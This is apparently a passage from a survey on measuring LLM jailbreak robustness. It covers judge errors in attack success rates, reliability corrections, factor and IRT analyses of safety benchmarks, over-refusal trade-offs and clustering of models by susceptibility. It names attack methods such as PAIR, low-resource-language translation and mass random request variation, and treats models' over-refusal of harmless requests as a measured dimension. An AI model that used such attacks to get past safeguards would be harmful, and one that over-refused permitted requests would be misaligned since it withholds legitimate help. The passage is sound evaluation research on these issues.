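A judge can miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. Let *a* be the true ASR, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The measured ASR will on average be:

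*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. The judge's *t* and *f* are 76% and 16% for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second. A judge's overall accuracy therefore cannot rule out a false difference between models. A tester who knows *t* and *f* for each model can solve the formula for *a* and get 50% for both.

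Nguyen and colleagues used three judges. The simplest looks for refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. The others are a trained classifier and a Qwen3 model that follows a written rubric. The table shows averages over the eight attacks and the results for PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly refines the request.

| Attack | Judge | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
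|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight | Keywords | 44.8 | 86.8 | 73.5 |
| Average of eight | Classifier | 14.8 | 27.5 | 17.8 |
| Average of eight | Rubric | 10.0 | 47.3 | 23.3 |
| PAIR | Keywords | 88 | 96 | 90 |
| PAIR | Classifier | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| PAIR | Rubric | 8 | 34 | 20 |

Under every judge, Llama 2 is the safest model on average and Vicuna the least safe. But the shapes of the models' profiles change almost completely with the judge, so each model appears to have different weaknesses. Under PAIR, Llama 2 is the most vulnerable model according to the classifier and the least vulnerable according to the rubric. The Pearson correlation between a model's eight keyword rates and its eight rubric rates is −0.02 for Llama 2, 0.06 for Vicuna and 0.14 for Qwen3.

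The judges' scores differed most for attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data. These attacks had the highest ASR of the eight by the keyword judge (96.0%) and the lowest by the rubric judge (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword judge was wrong about those, but nobody has checked the rubric judge against independent human labels in this setting.

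*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. The best judge, JADES, splits a request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 answers in one dataset and 95.2% of 330 in the other. Each dataset came from the makers of one of the judges, but JADES did best even on the one from another judge's makers.

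A judge can get the ASR nearly right while making many mistakes. The judge from JailbreakBench, a common test suite, matched the human labels on 85.5% of the 330 answers. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 successful jailbreaks. Its ASR would be 26%, close to the true 22%, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. They might not cancel for another model or attack.

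*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much lower accuracy. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The classifier from HarmBench, another test suite, was 88.3% accurate on Mu's larger dataset, but here it was right on only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unaltered requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of answers. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. But flagged answers are the ones that count towards an ASR, and people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers to be harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. This attack tries up to 10,000 random variations of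 a request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will report a successful attack on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if the model never fails. With agents, a judge that reads only the text may also count attacks as successful when the agent never carried them out.

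Language models used as judges can change their verdicts from one run to the next. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful only after a set number of harmful verdicts in a row. When ten were required, one attack's success rate was 86% with the judge's temperature at 0 and 32% with it at 1. The attacks ranked in the same order however many verdicts were required, which suggests that rankings are more stable than rates. But the test used only ten requests, too few to detect small changes in order.

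### Missing entries

Some entries in published tables are estimates. Ulurmak and Kurban compiled seven indicators for ten models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, from public documents, and marked 13 of the 70 entries as estimated. In a separate table of sources, they labeled 27 entries as estimated, including eight of the ten for robustness to 100 attempts. They explain that the two sets of labels serve different purposes, but a reader who saw only the first set would think the 100-attempt column was far more reliable than it is.

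In that column, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 do better than all four closed models, although they do worse than three of them on a single attempt. This apparent change in ranking is uncertain because only the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 came directly from published results. Ulurmak and Kurban do not offer the panel as a ranking, and they warn against extrapolating from one attempt to many.

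Filling in a missing score can change a profile's shape. Using the model's own average makes the profile flatter, and using the average of other models makes the model look more typical. Comparing models only on tests for which they all have scores avoids both problems, but leaves fewer tests. Missing scores are also unlikely to be random, since developers choose which results to publish.

### Reliability and correcting for noise

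Researchers can estimate how much of a profile is noise by measuring it twice. To compute split-half reliability, they randomly divide the requests under each condition into two halves, calculate a profile from each half, and correlate the two profiles. They usually average over many random splits. Each half contains only half the data, so the correlation *r* understates the reliability of the full profile. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

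*R* = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

Noise also weakens the correlation between two different models' profiles. To estimate what the correlation would be without noise, researchers divide the observed value by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

Suppose the split-half correlations are 0.60 for one model and 0.43 for another, so the reliabilities are 0.75 and 0.60. If the observed correlation between the two profiles is 0.40, the corrected value is 0.40 / √(0.75 × 0.60), or about 0.60. The observed correlation therefore understates how similar the models are.

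The same method can show that a low correlation is real. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text affected eight models on each question of several exams, using 20 answers with the text and 20 without. On MMLU-Pro, the reliability was at least 0.75 for every model, so a true correlation of 0.5 between two models would have appeared as 0.375 or more. The observed correlations were close to zero, too low for noise alone to explain. The reliability figures come from splitting repeated answers to the same questions, so they cover randomness in the output but not in the choice of questions.

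The number of requests a profile needs depends on how much the models really differ. With 50 requests and an ASR near 30%, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, or a variance of about 42. If a model's true departures from the pattern common to all models have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability of those departures is 100 / (100 + 42), or 0.70. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the reliability falls to 0.37, and reaching 0.70 would take about 200 requests per condition. Testers who do not first subtract each column's average will get higher reliability figures, because shared difficulty also raises this correlation.

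Both correction formulas are only approximate for rank correlations, as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) points out. If the reliability estimates are too low, the corrected correlation will be too high, a problem that *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports for short questionnaires. The corrected value can even exceed 1.

A profile can be reliable and still be wrong. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports reliabilities above 0.92 for questionnaires in which models described themselves, even though those descriptions differed from what the models did. A keyword judge can also repeat its errors consistently. It always gives the same answer the same verdict, so it would count Vicuna's harmless translations as successful attacks in both halves of the data.

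## How many dimensions the scores contain

If models differed only in their overall level, one number per model would be enough to reproduce a table of scores, apart from noise and the difficulty of each test. If the shapes of their profiles also differ, reproducing the table takes more numbers per model. Researchers estimate how many with two related methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and factor analysis. They have mostly studied capability tests, such as mathematics and programming exams, but in 2026 several groups analyzed safety benchmarks.

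### Principal components

PCA starts from a table with one row per model and one column per test. The researcher rescales each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test dominates because its scores are widely spread. The researcher then computes the correlation between every pair of columns. PCA uses these correlations to find the first component, which is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model when the squares of the weights add up to 1. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as tests.

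A component's eigenvalue is its variance. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, so dividing an eigenvalue by that number gives the share of variance its component explains. If *p* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with each other, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (*p* − 1) × *r* and each of the others is 1 − *r*. For eight tests with correlations of 0.5, the first component explains 4.5 / 8, or 56%, and each of the other seven explains about 6%. If the tests were uncorrelated, every component would explain 12.5%.

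When the first component's weights are all positive and similar, the component is close to a plain average of the scores, so it roughly measures the level of a profile. Later components mix positive and negative weights and describe the profile's shape, such as being good at programming and bad at mathematics for a model of that level.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis assumes that a few latent factors produce the scores, and that each test also has some variation of its own. A model's rescaled score on test *j* is:

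*x*(*j*) = *λ*(*j*, 1) × *f*(1) + *λ*(*j*, 2) × *f*(2) + … + *e*(*j*)

Here *f*(1) and *f*(2) are the model's positions on the factors, the loadings *λ* show how strongly the test depends on each factor, and *e*(*j*) is the part specific to the test, including measurement error. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a single factor, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The factor explains 81% of the variance of the first test and 64% of the second. The software finds loadings that give correlations as close as possible to the observed ones.

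PCA has no separate term for the peculiarities of a test. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that it treats all variance as shared, so a quirk such as an unusual answer format can end up in the components. Factor analysis has such a term, but with two or more factors, many different sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well, and researchers pick one that is easy to interpret. The names of the factors are therefore interpretations, and the split of variance between them depends partly on this choice.

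### How many to keep

Even random data have a largest component, so parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, checks whether the observed components are larger than chance would produce. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a typical version. It generates 500 random datasets with the same number of models and tests as the real one, and keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalues in the random data. It then compares the second eigenvalue with the second eigenvalues in the random data, and so on, stopping at the first factor that fails.

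When a panel has few models, the first component must explain a larger share of the variance to pass. In Wang and colleagues' audit of agent-safety benchmarks, which had 18 models and five scores, the threshold was about 44%, and the first component explained 41% when they used ranks.

One score is a fair summary of several tests if only one factor passes, every test has a sizeable loading on it in the same direction, and the correlations that remain after removing it are close to zero. A large first component is not enough, because a second factor that explains 10% of the variance among all models may explain most of the difference between two models of similar level, and buyers usually choose between such models. If some tests load in the opposite direction, a plain average cancels out part of what the tests measure. Even a single factor that meets all three conditions covers only the kinds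 of test in the table.

At the opposite extreme, every test in a table measures a separate ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) models this formally by setting all correlations between benchmarks to zero, and describes it as the naive assumption of many leaderboards. Capability scores are far from this extreme.

### Capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that it describes as a single "general capability" scale. For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve converts a model's position on the scale into an expected score. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined how much such a scale leaves out, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

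The first component explained about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30 on the 12 benchmarks that mattered most, so it resembles an average. The second component was on the borderline of what random data would produce, and the rest looked like noise. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

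The second component had positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were from OpenAI, hence the nickname "Claudiness". The component is borderline and could be a fluke, but later data partly support it. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their general index would predict, and the pattern continued in recent models. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general index in that subject.

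Epoch AI has also computed rank correlations among 15 benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in programming nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are imprecise.

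Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, but developers train them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

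In the deep world, a high general score would be a good sign even for a task nobody has tested, but in the contingent world only for tasks that developers had worked on. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data points the same way, though such training might also generalise well. A better test would be a benchmark of a skill that models have never trained on, but outsiders do not know what is in the training data.

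### An item-level study of safety

Safety scores fit a single dimension less well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) covers eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 models. The models range from ones with a billion parameters to commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, but none are from the newer Fable or GPT-6 families.

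Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates each test-taker's ability together with the properties of each item. Here the test-takers are models, and a correct answer is whatever response the benchmark rewards. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (*θ* − *b*)))

The model's ability is *θ*. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success, and its discrimination, *a*, is how sharply that chance rises with ability around that point. If *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, a model with an ability of 1 has a 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, chance of success, and a model with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance. If *a* were only 0.5, the chances would be 56% and 44%, and the item would barely distinguish the two models. Estimates of ability therefore give more weight to items with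 high discrimination, whereas an ordinary score counts all items equally.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first fitted this formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight abilities. They then ran a factor analysis on the correlations between those abilities, using only the 134 models with a valid verdict on every item. Of the other 58 models, 23 lacked results on at least one benchmark, and the remaining 35 each had at least one answer that a judge had failed to score.

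One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The single factor reproduced the correlations poorly. On a common index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.95, the two-factor model scored 0.88 and the three-factor model 0.97. The researchers chose three factors, which group the benchmarks as follows.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Judge |
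|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity program and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

Refusal strictness is how readily a model declines a request that looks harmful. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB reward refusals of harmful requests, and abilities on the first two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal by rewarding models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses more of everything scores higher on the first three benchmarks and lower on the fourth, so OR-Bench-Hard loads in the opposite direction. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are between −0.67 and −0.77.

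An average hides this trade-off. Suppose a cautious model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones, while a permissive model refuses 60% of harmful requests and 25% of harmless ones. The cautious model scores 95 for refusing harmful requests and 40 for answering harmless ones, the permissive model scores 60 and 75, and both average 67.5. Reversing the over-refusal score before averaging makes both benchmarks rank the models in the same order, but the average then measures strictness, so a higher average doesn't always mean a better model.

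The truthfulness factor is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. It consists of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer, which is a less obvious fit because it tests refusal of harmful requests. The third factor has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness and includes Health-ORSC and AdvBench. Its name suits Health-ORSC, which tests how models handle health questions where the harm depends on context, but it suits AdvBench less well because AdvBench is another ordinary refusal test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say the factor names summarize the loadings and still need validation.

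The factors in the table also divide the benchmarks exactly by type of judge, which is another reason for caution. Some of the separation between AdvBench and HarmBench may come from scoring one by matching phrases and the other with a language model. The type of judge cannot explain why over-refusal runs opposite to refusal, since language models judged all four benchmarks in that group.

### Two factors or three

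The number of factors in the safety study depends on the method. Parallel analysis gives three with the kind of factor analysis used for the main results, and two with PCA. The study also fitted statistical models with one to four dimensions directly to the 5,055 items on which the 134 language models varied, rather than to the eight separate abilities. Two dimensions gave the best BIC, a criterion that penalises complexity. Predictions for language models left out of the fit kept improving up to four dimensions, but the third dimension added less than half as much improvement as the second, and the fourth about a third as much as the third.

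One version of parallel analysis on the individual items allowed as many as 22 components, but it overcounts when items far outnumber models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that there are at least two dimensions but say they cannot clearly decide between two and three. The second and third factors in the table rest on two benchmarks each, so dropping or replacing one benchmark could remove a factor.

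### Short tests

If a few factors explain most of the differences, a short test should be able to measure them. An item is most informative about a model's ability when its discrimination (*a*) is high and the model's probability of passing (*P*) is about one half. In the two-parameter formula, the information from an item is *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*). For the item above with *a* = 2, the information is 1 for a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty and 0.07 for a model two units above it.

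Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this measure to build three 25-item tests, one for each factor. In each of 20 random splits, they chose the items using three quarters of the models and checked the results on the rest. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the ranking from each short test and the full ranking.

| Factor | Chosen items | Random items |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
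| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The 75 items make up under 2% of the suite. Careful selection helped a lot for truthfulness, but random items did nearly as well for the other two factors. An adaptive test, which picks each item based on the model's earlier answers, needed about ten items to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and its errors were 18% to 34% lower than those from ten random items. By 50 items, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

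In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) estimated one ability per model on each of six safety benchmarks, which can separate models near the top of the scale. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. On 1,000 items, a model that scores 95.7% fails 43 times, while one that scores 99.9% fails once. Because they assumed a single ability within each benchmark, their results cannot show how many abilities a benchmark measures.

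Short tests recover the factors, but the factors do not capture much of a model's profile. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-item test could not tell apart on any of the eight benchmarks. The typical pair still got different verdicts on 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of this is noise, since a model retested on TruthfulQA typically got a different verdict on 25% of items, compared with 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer. If the other six benchmarks were as steady as Do-Not-Answer, a retested model would get different verdicts on roughly 320 items across all eight, so most of the difference between paired models would not be noise.

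### Safety scores and capability

An earlier paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from capability. It ran a PCA on 12 capability benchmarks and used each model's position on the first component as its capability score. This component explained 71% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which have had no training as chatbots. The paper then computed the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, and treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

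Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which developers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62, while the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68. Ren and colleagues warned that a developer could train a larger model and present the resulting gains as safety progress, which they called safetywashing. A rising score on a highly correlated benchmark is therefore poor evidence of work on safety in particular, though the benchmark can still be useful, because a model that makes fewer mistakes may well be safer in some uses.

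The chat models in that study were from the generation of Llama 3 and Mixtral. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 48 benchmarks, after dropping eight of the original 56 that failed to separate models or had formatting problems. They too found that some safety benchmarks follow capability. Models' accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A model can get a BBQ question wrong through prejudice or through poor reasoning. For example, it might read that Maria and John often go to the gym and be asked who is strong, when the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

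Desai and colleagues add that more capable models did worse on some safety benchmarks, particularly those for privacy and unsafe behaviour. They also compared safety benchmarks with each other, which Ren and colleagues had not set out to do. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing, such as refusal or bias, often had correlations near or below zero. Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated much more strongly, but they correlated about as strongly with most capability benchmarks with other labels. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

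Desai and colleagues tested directly whether two benchmarks share a dimension. They hid a fifth of the answers, fitted each pair of benchmarks once with a single ability and once with two, and compared how well each version predicted the hidden answers. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, using two abilities improved predictions by 0.012 on average for capability benchmarks with the same label, 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label, and 0.062 for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal one. A single dimension of strictness would also produce a large gain for that last pair, because the single-ability version could not represent two tests that run in opposite directions. The result therefore does not prove that refusal and over-refusal are separate dimensions.

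Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks by format (multiple choice, exact match or a language model as judge) and found that a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. This result strengthens the suspicion that language-model judges contribute to the three factors in the IRT study.

### Why the studies disagree

Published estimates of the first factor vary widely. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed well-known capability benchmarks. Kearns used 19 reasoning tasks and a very large collection of open models.

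| Study | Models | Tests | Variance in first factor | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 62% | 5 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 | 47% | 2 or 3 |

The range of models tested strongly affects how correlated their scores are. Suppose half the models are old and average 30% on every test, and half are new and average 80%. Within each group, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points and are uncorrelated across tests. Across all the models, every pair of tests still has a correlation of 625 / 725, or 0.86. With five tests, the first component explains 89% of the variance, but it is useless for choosing between two new models. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, since one of its benchmarks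 spans models from 2019 to 2025.

Krakauer measured this effect by subtracting each test's trend over time and analysing what was left. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and that component was still the only one to pass parallel analysis. Progress over time therefore explains part of the general factor, but not most of it. Krakauer also reports that on four tests the first component's share fell from 92% among models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. He interprets this as growing specialisation. However, the later group contains only four models, and with so few, even random scores would put about 60% of the variance in the first component.

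Model size has a similar effect to release date. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between the reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is partly a proxy for size, but the factor analyses suggest that it depends more on the shape of the scoring scale. In the raw scores, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. After a transformation that allows for scores flattening near the floor and ceiling, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, and adding size to the analysis hardly changed these figures.

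A larger panel also lets smaller factors pass. With thousands of models, the random eigenvalues in parallel analysis are all close to 1, so even a minor pattern exceeds them. Finding five factors among 4,395 models is therefore compatible with finding one among 19. The same data can fit both a one-factor and a multi-factor description. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and up to three factors passed.

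The choice of tests matters at least as much. If Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had included only HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, they would probably have found a single safety factor, and a company could have reported the average of the three without revealing that strict models also refuse harmless requests. None of these studies scored models on different types of attack using the same set of requests, so the number of dimensions they found does not apply directly to jailbreak profiles.

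## Grouping models by their profiles

Models can differ along a few dimensions without falling into separate groups. On refusal strictness, for example, most models might be either strict or permissive, with few in between, and then a new model's group is informative. If models are instead spread evenly over the whole range, any boundary between groups is arbitrary, and a buyer learns more from the few models most similar to the new one.

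### From profiles to groups

Cluster analysis divides objects into groups whose members are more like each other than like objects in other groups. A researcher who clusters models has to make several choices, and each can change the groups.

The researcher first chooses features, the measurements that describe each model. These may be failure rates under each condition, scores on single items or the text of the model's answers. (The same steps can group test items instead of models.) The researcher then decides whether to subtract each model's average. An example with four imaginary models shows why this matters.

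| Model | Failure rates (%) | Average | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 10, 20, 10, 20 | 15 | −5, +5, −5, +5 |
| M2 | 50, 60, 50, 60 | 55 | −5, +5, −5, +5 |
| M3 | 20, 10, 20, 10 | 15 | +5, −5, +5, −5 |
| M4 | 60, 50, 60, 50 | 55 | +5, −5, +5, −5 |

The researcher also needs a measure of distance, usually Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. On the raw failure rates, M1 is 20 away from M3, 80 from M2 and 82 from M4, so the models group by level, M1 with M3 and M2 with M4. After subtraction, M1 is 0 away from M2 and 20 from both M3 and M4, so they group by shape instead, M1 with M2 and M3 with M4.

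Subtracting each column's average doesn't change Euclidean distances, because it shifts every model by the same amount, but it does change correlations. Some researchers use 1 minus the Pearson correlation as the distance, which ignores both a model's average failure rate and how widely its rates vary around that average. By that measure, a model with failure rates of 10, 90, 10 and 90 would be identical to M1.

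Hierarchical clustering starts with every model in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Under average linkage, the distance between two groups is the mean distance between their members. Under Ward linkage, the closest groups are the two whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. With raw failure rates and average linkage, M1 merges with M3 and M2 with M4, each at a distance of 20, and the two pairs merge at 81. A tree diagram, or dendrogram, records the mergers, and cutting the tree at any height between 20 and 81 leaves two groups.

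The other common method, k-medoids, picks *k* of the models as representatives, called medoids, and assigns every other model to the nearest one. It searches for the medoids that minimize the total distance from the models to their assigned medoids. Because a medoid is a real model, a developer can run further tests on it.

Researchers often choose the number of groups with the silhouette score. For each model, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its group, and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The silhouette is:

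*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A value near 1 means the model is much closer to its own group than to any other, 0 means it is on a border, and a negative value means it would fit better in another group. For M1 in the raw data, *a* is 20 and *b* is 81, so *s* is 0.75. After subtraction, *s* is 1. Both values are high, so the silhouette does not help to choose between level and shape. A rough convention treats an average above 0.7 as strong, above 0.5 as reasonable and above 0.25 as weak, though high values are harder to reach with many features. Researchers usually try several values of *k* and keep the one with the highest average. The formula needs at least two groups, so this rule can never show that there is only one.

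### Checking that the groups are real

Resampling tests whether the groups are stable. The researcher clusters many random samples of the models or conditions and compares each result with the original grouping. A common measure of agreement is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. Stable groups are not necessarily well separated, because an algorithm can divide continuous data at the same place every time. *Exploratory cluster analysis of self-reported adverse events associated with antidepressants*, a medical study of 500 patients, found two groups with an average index of 0.916 over 1,000 resamples but a silhouette score, which measures separation, of only 0.219.

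A random baseline shows what silhouette score to expect when no groups exist. One simple way to build it is to shuffle each column's values among the models, cluster the shuffled table, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If few of the shuffled tables score as high as the real one, chance is unlikely to explain the real score.

Shuffling destroys the correlations between columns, so when models differ mainly in level, a smooth range from robust to fragile can look clustered compared with the shuffled data. If many models are evenly spaced along a line, cutting the line in the middle gives an average silhouette of about 0.63, which counts as reasonable under the convention above. A fairer baseline is a set of random models drawn from a single cloud with the same correlations as the real data.

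Small panels also make groups hard to detect. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, simulated data with known groups and counted how often common methods detected them, using a silhouette of 0.5 as the threshold. They recommend 20 to 30 cases per expected group. Even then, standard methods needed the centres of the groups to be about four standard deviations apart, and a group with a tenth of the cases needed a wider gap. Fuzzy clustering, which gives each case partial membership of several groups, worked at a separation of three. By this standard, a search for three types of model needs at least 60 models.

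High silhouette scores from tiny datasets deserve little weight. *FailureScope* (2026) reports a score of 0.71 for three groups, but it grouped only nine combinations of attack and model, with two measurements each. On single-turn benchmarks, the same method produced 25 groups with a score of 0.12.

Groups can also repeat what a ranking already shows. *HarmChip* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would help to sabotage computer chips when the request looked like routine engineering. It clustered 15 models by the wording of their answers and found three tiers. Models in the first tier mostly refused, with an attack success rate (ASR) below 17%. The second tier had ASRs of 9% to 50%, and the third almost always complied. The tiers largely follow ASR, as expected, because refusals tend to share phrases. The same tiers appeared with an easier set of requests, which is evidence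 that the tiers are stable but not that there are gaps between them. On the harder set, the jump in ASR from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47.2% for the next model falls inside the middle tier, which also includes Claude Opus 4.6.

### A map of 82 models

The largest study of this kind places models on a map before looking for groups. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) sent 2,622 requests to 82 models from 24 providers. The models range from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5, so they predate the strongest models of December 2026. Each request is the last message of a longer attack conversation, sent without the earlier turns. The requests cover 11 harmful categories and one harmless one.

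The map uses the text of the answers, with no verdict on whether an attack succeeded. An embedding program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar content or style get similar lists. Let *g*(*i*, *j*) be the list for model *i*'s answer to request *j*, and *m* the number of requests. The distance between models *i* and *k* is:

*D*(*i*, *k*) = √(Σ ‖*g*(*i*, *j*) − *g*(*k*, *j*)‖² / *m*)

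If two models' answers are 3 apart on one request and 4 apart on another, the distance between the models is √((9 + 16) / 2), or about 3.5. Multidimensional scaling then gives each model a position in a space with few dimensions, usually eight here, so that the distances between positions match *D* as closely as possible. This method does not subtract the level, and models that refuse often tend to be close together because their refusals look alike.

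To test whether position predicts ASR, Helm and colleagues repeatedly divided 79 of the models into 50 with known ASRs and 29 to predict. For each of the 29, they used between 1 and 100 random requests to find its position, then estimated its ASR on the full set from the models around it. They compared this with several alternatives:

- the ASR on the few requests themselves;
- the average ASR of known models from the same provider;
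- the Rasch model, a version of item response theory in which all items have the same discrimination.

With five requests, the observed ASR is very noisy. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points. The map helps because it uses the content of the answers as well as whether each attack worked. Taking a weighted average of the map's prediction and the observed ASR reduced the average error by 5.2 points compared with the observed ASR alone, and it beat the provider average. From ten requests onwards, the Rasch model was more accurate than the map by itself. Combining the map, the Rasch model and the observed ASR worked best, with an average error of 10.8 points at five requests, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model.

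By 50 requests, the weighted average's advantage in accuracy over the observed ASR had shrunk to 0.3 points. The study's main result is that 50 requests, about 98% fewer than the full test, are enough to identify the most susceptible quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would get about 0.25. But at that point the weighted average gave 84% of the weight to the observed ASR, so this result comes mostly from ordinary sampling.

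Harmless requests worked about as well as a typical harmful category for building the map. Helm and colleagues conclude that the map captures a model's general posture rather than its particular weaknesses, and that testers may not need to expose a model to harmful content. The harmless requests probably worked partly because they share the form or style of harmful ones. The over-refusal benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that a strict model will refuse some of them. Questions about cooking might be much less useful for predicting a model's ASR. The result also suggests that the map mostly predicts the level of a model's ASR, which is what the researchers used it for.

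They repeated the exercise with a single model, Gemma 3 4B, under 100 different system prompts. ASR ranged from 22% to 80% depending on the prompt, so one model covered much of the range seen across separate models. The map again helped most with few requests. With 50 requests, the score for finding the quarter of prompts that left the model most susceptible was 0.86.

### Three representatives for a whole population

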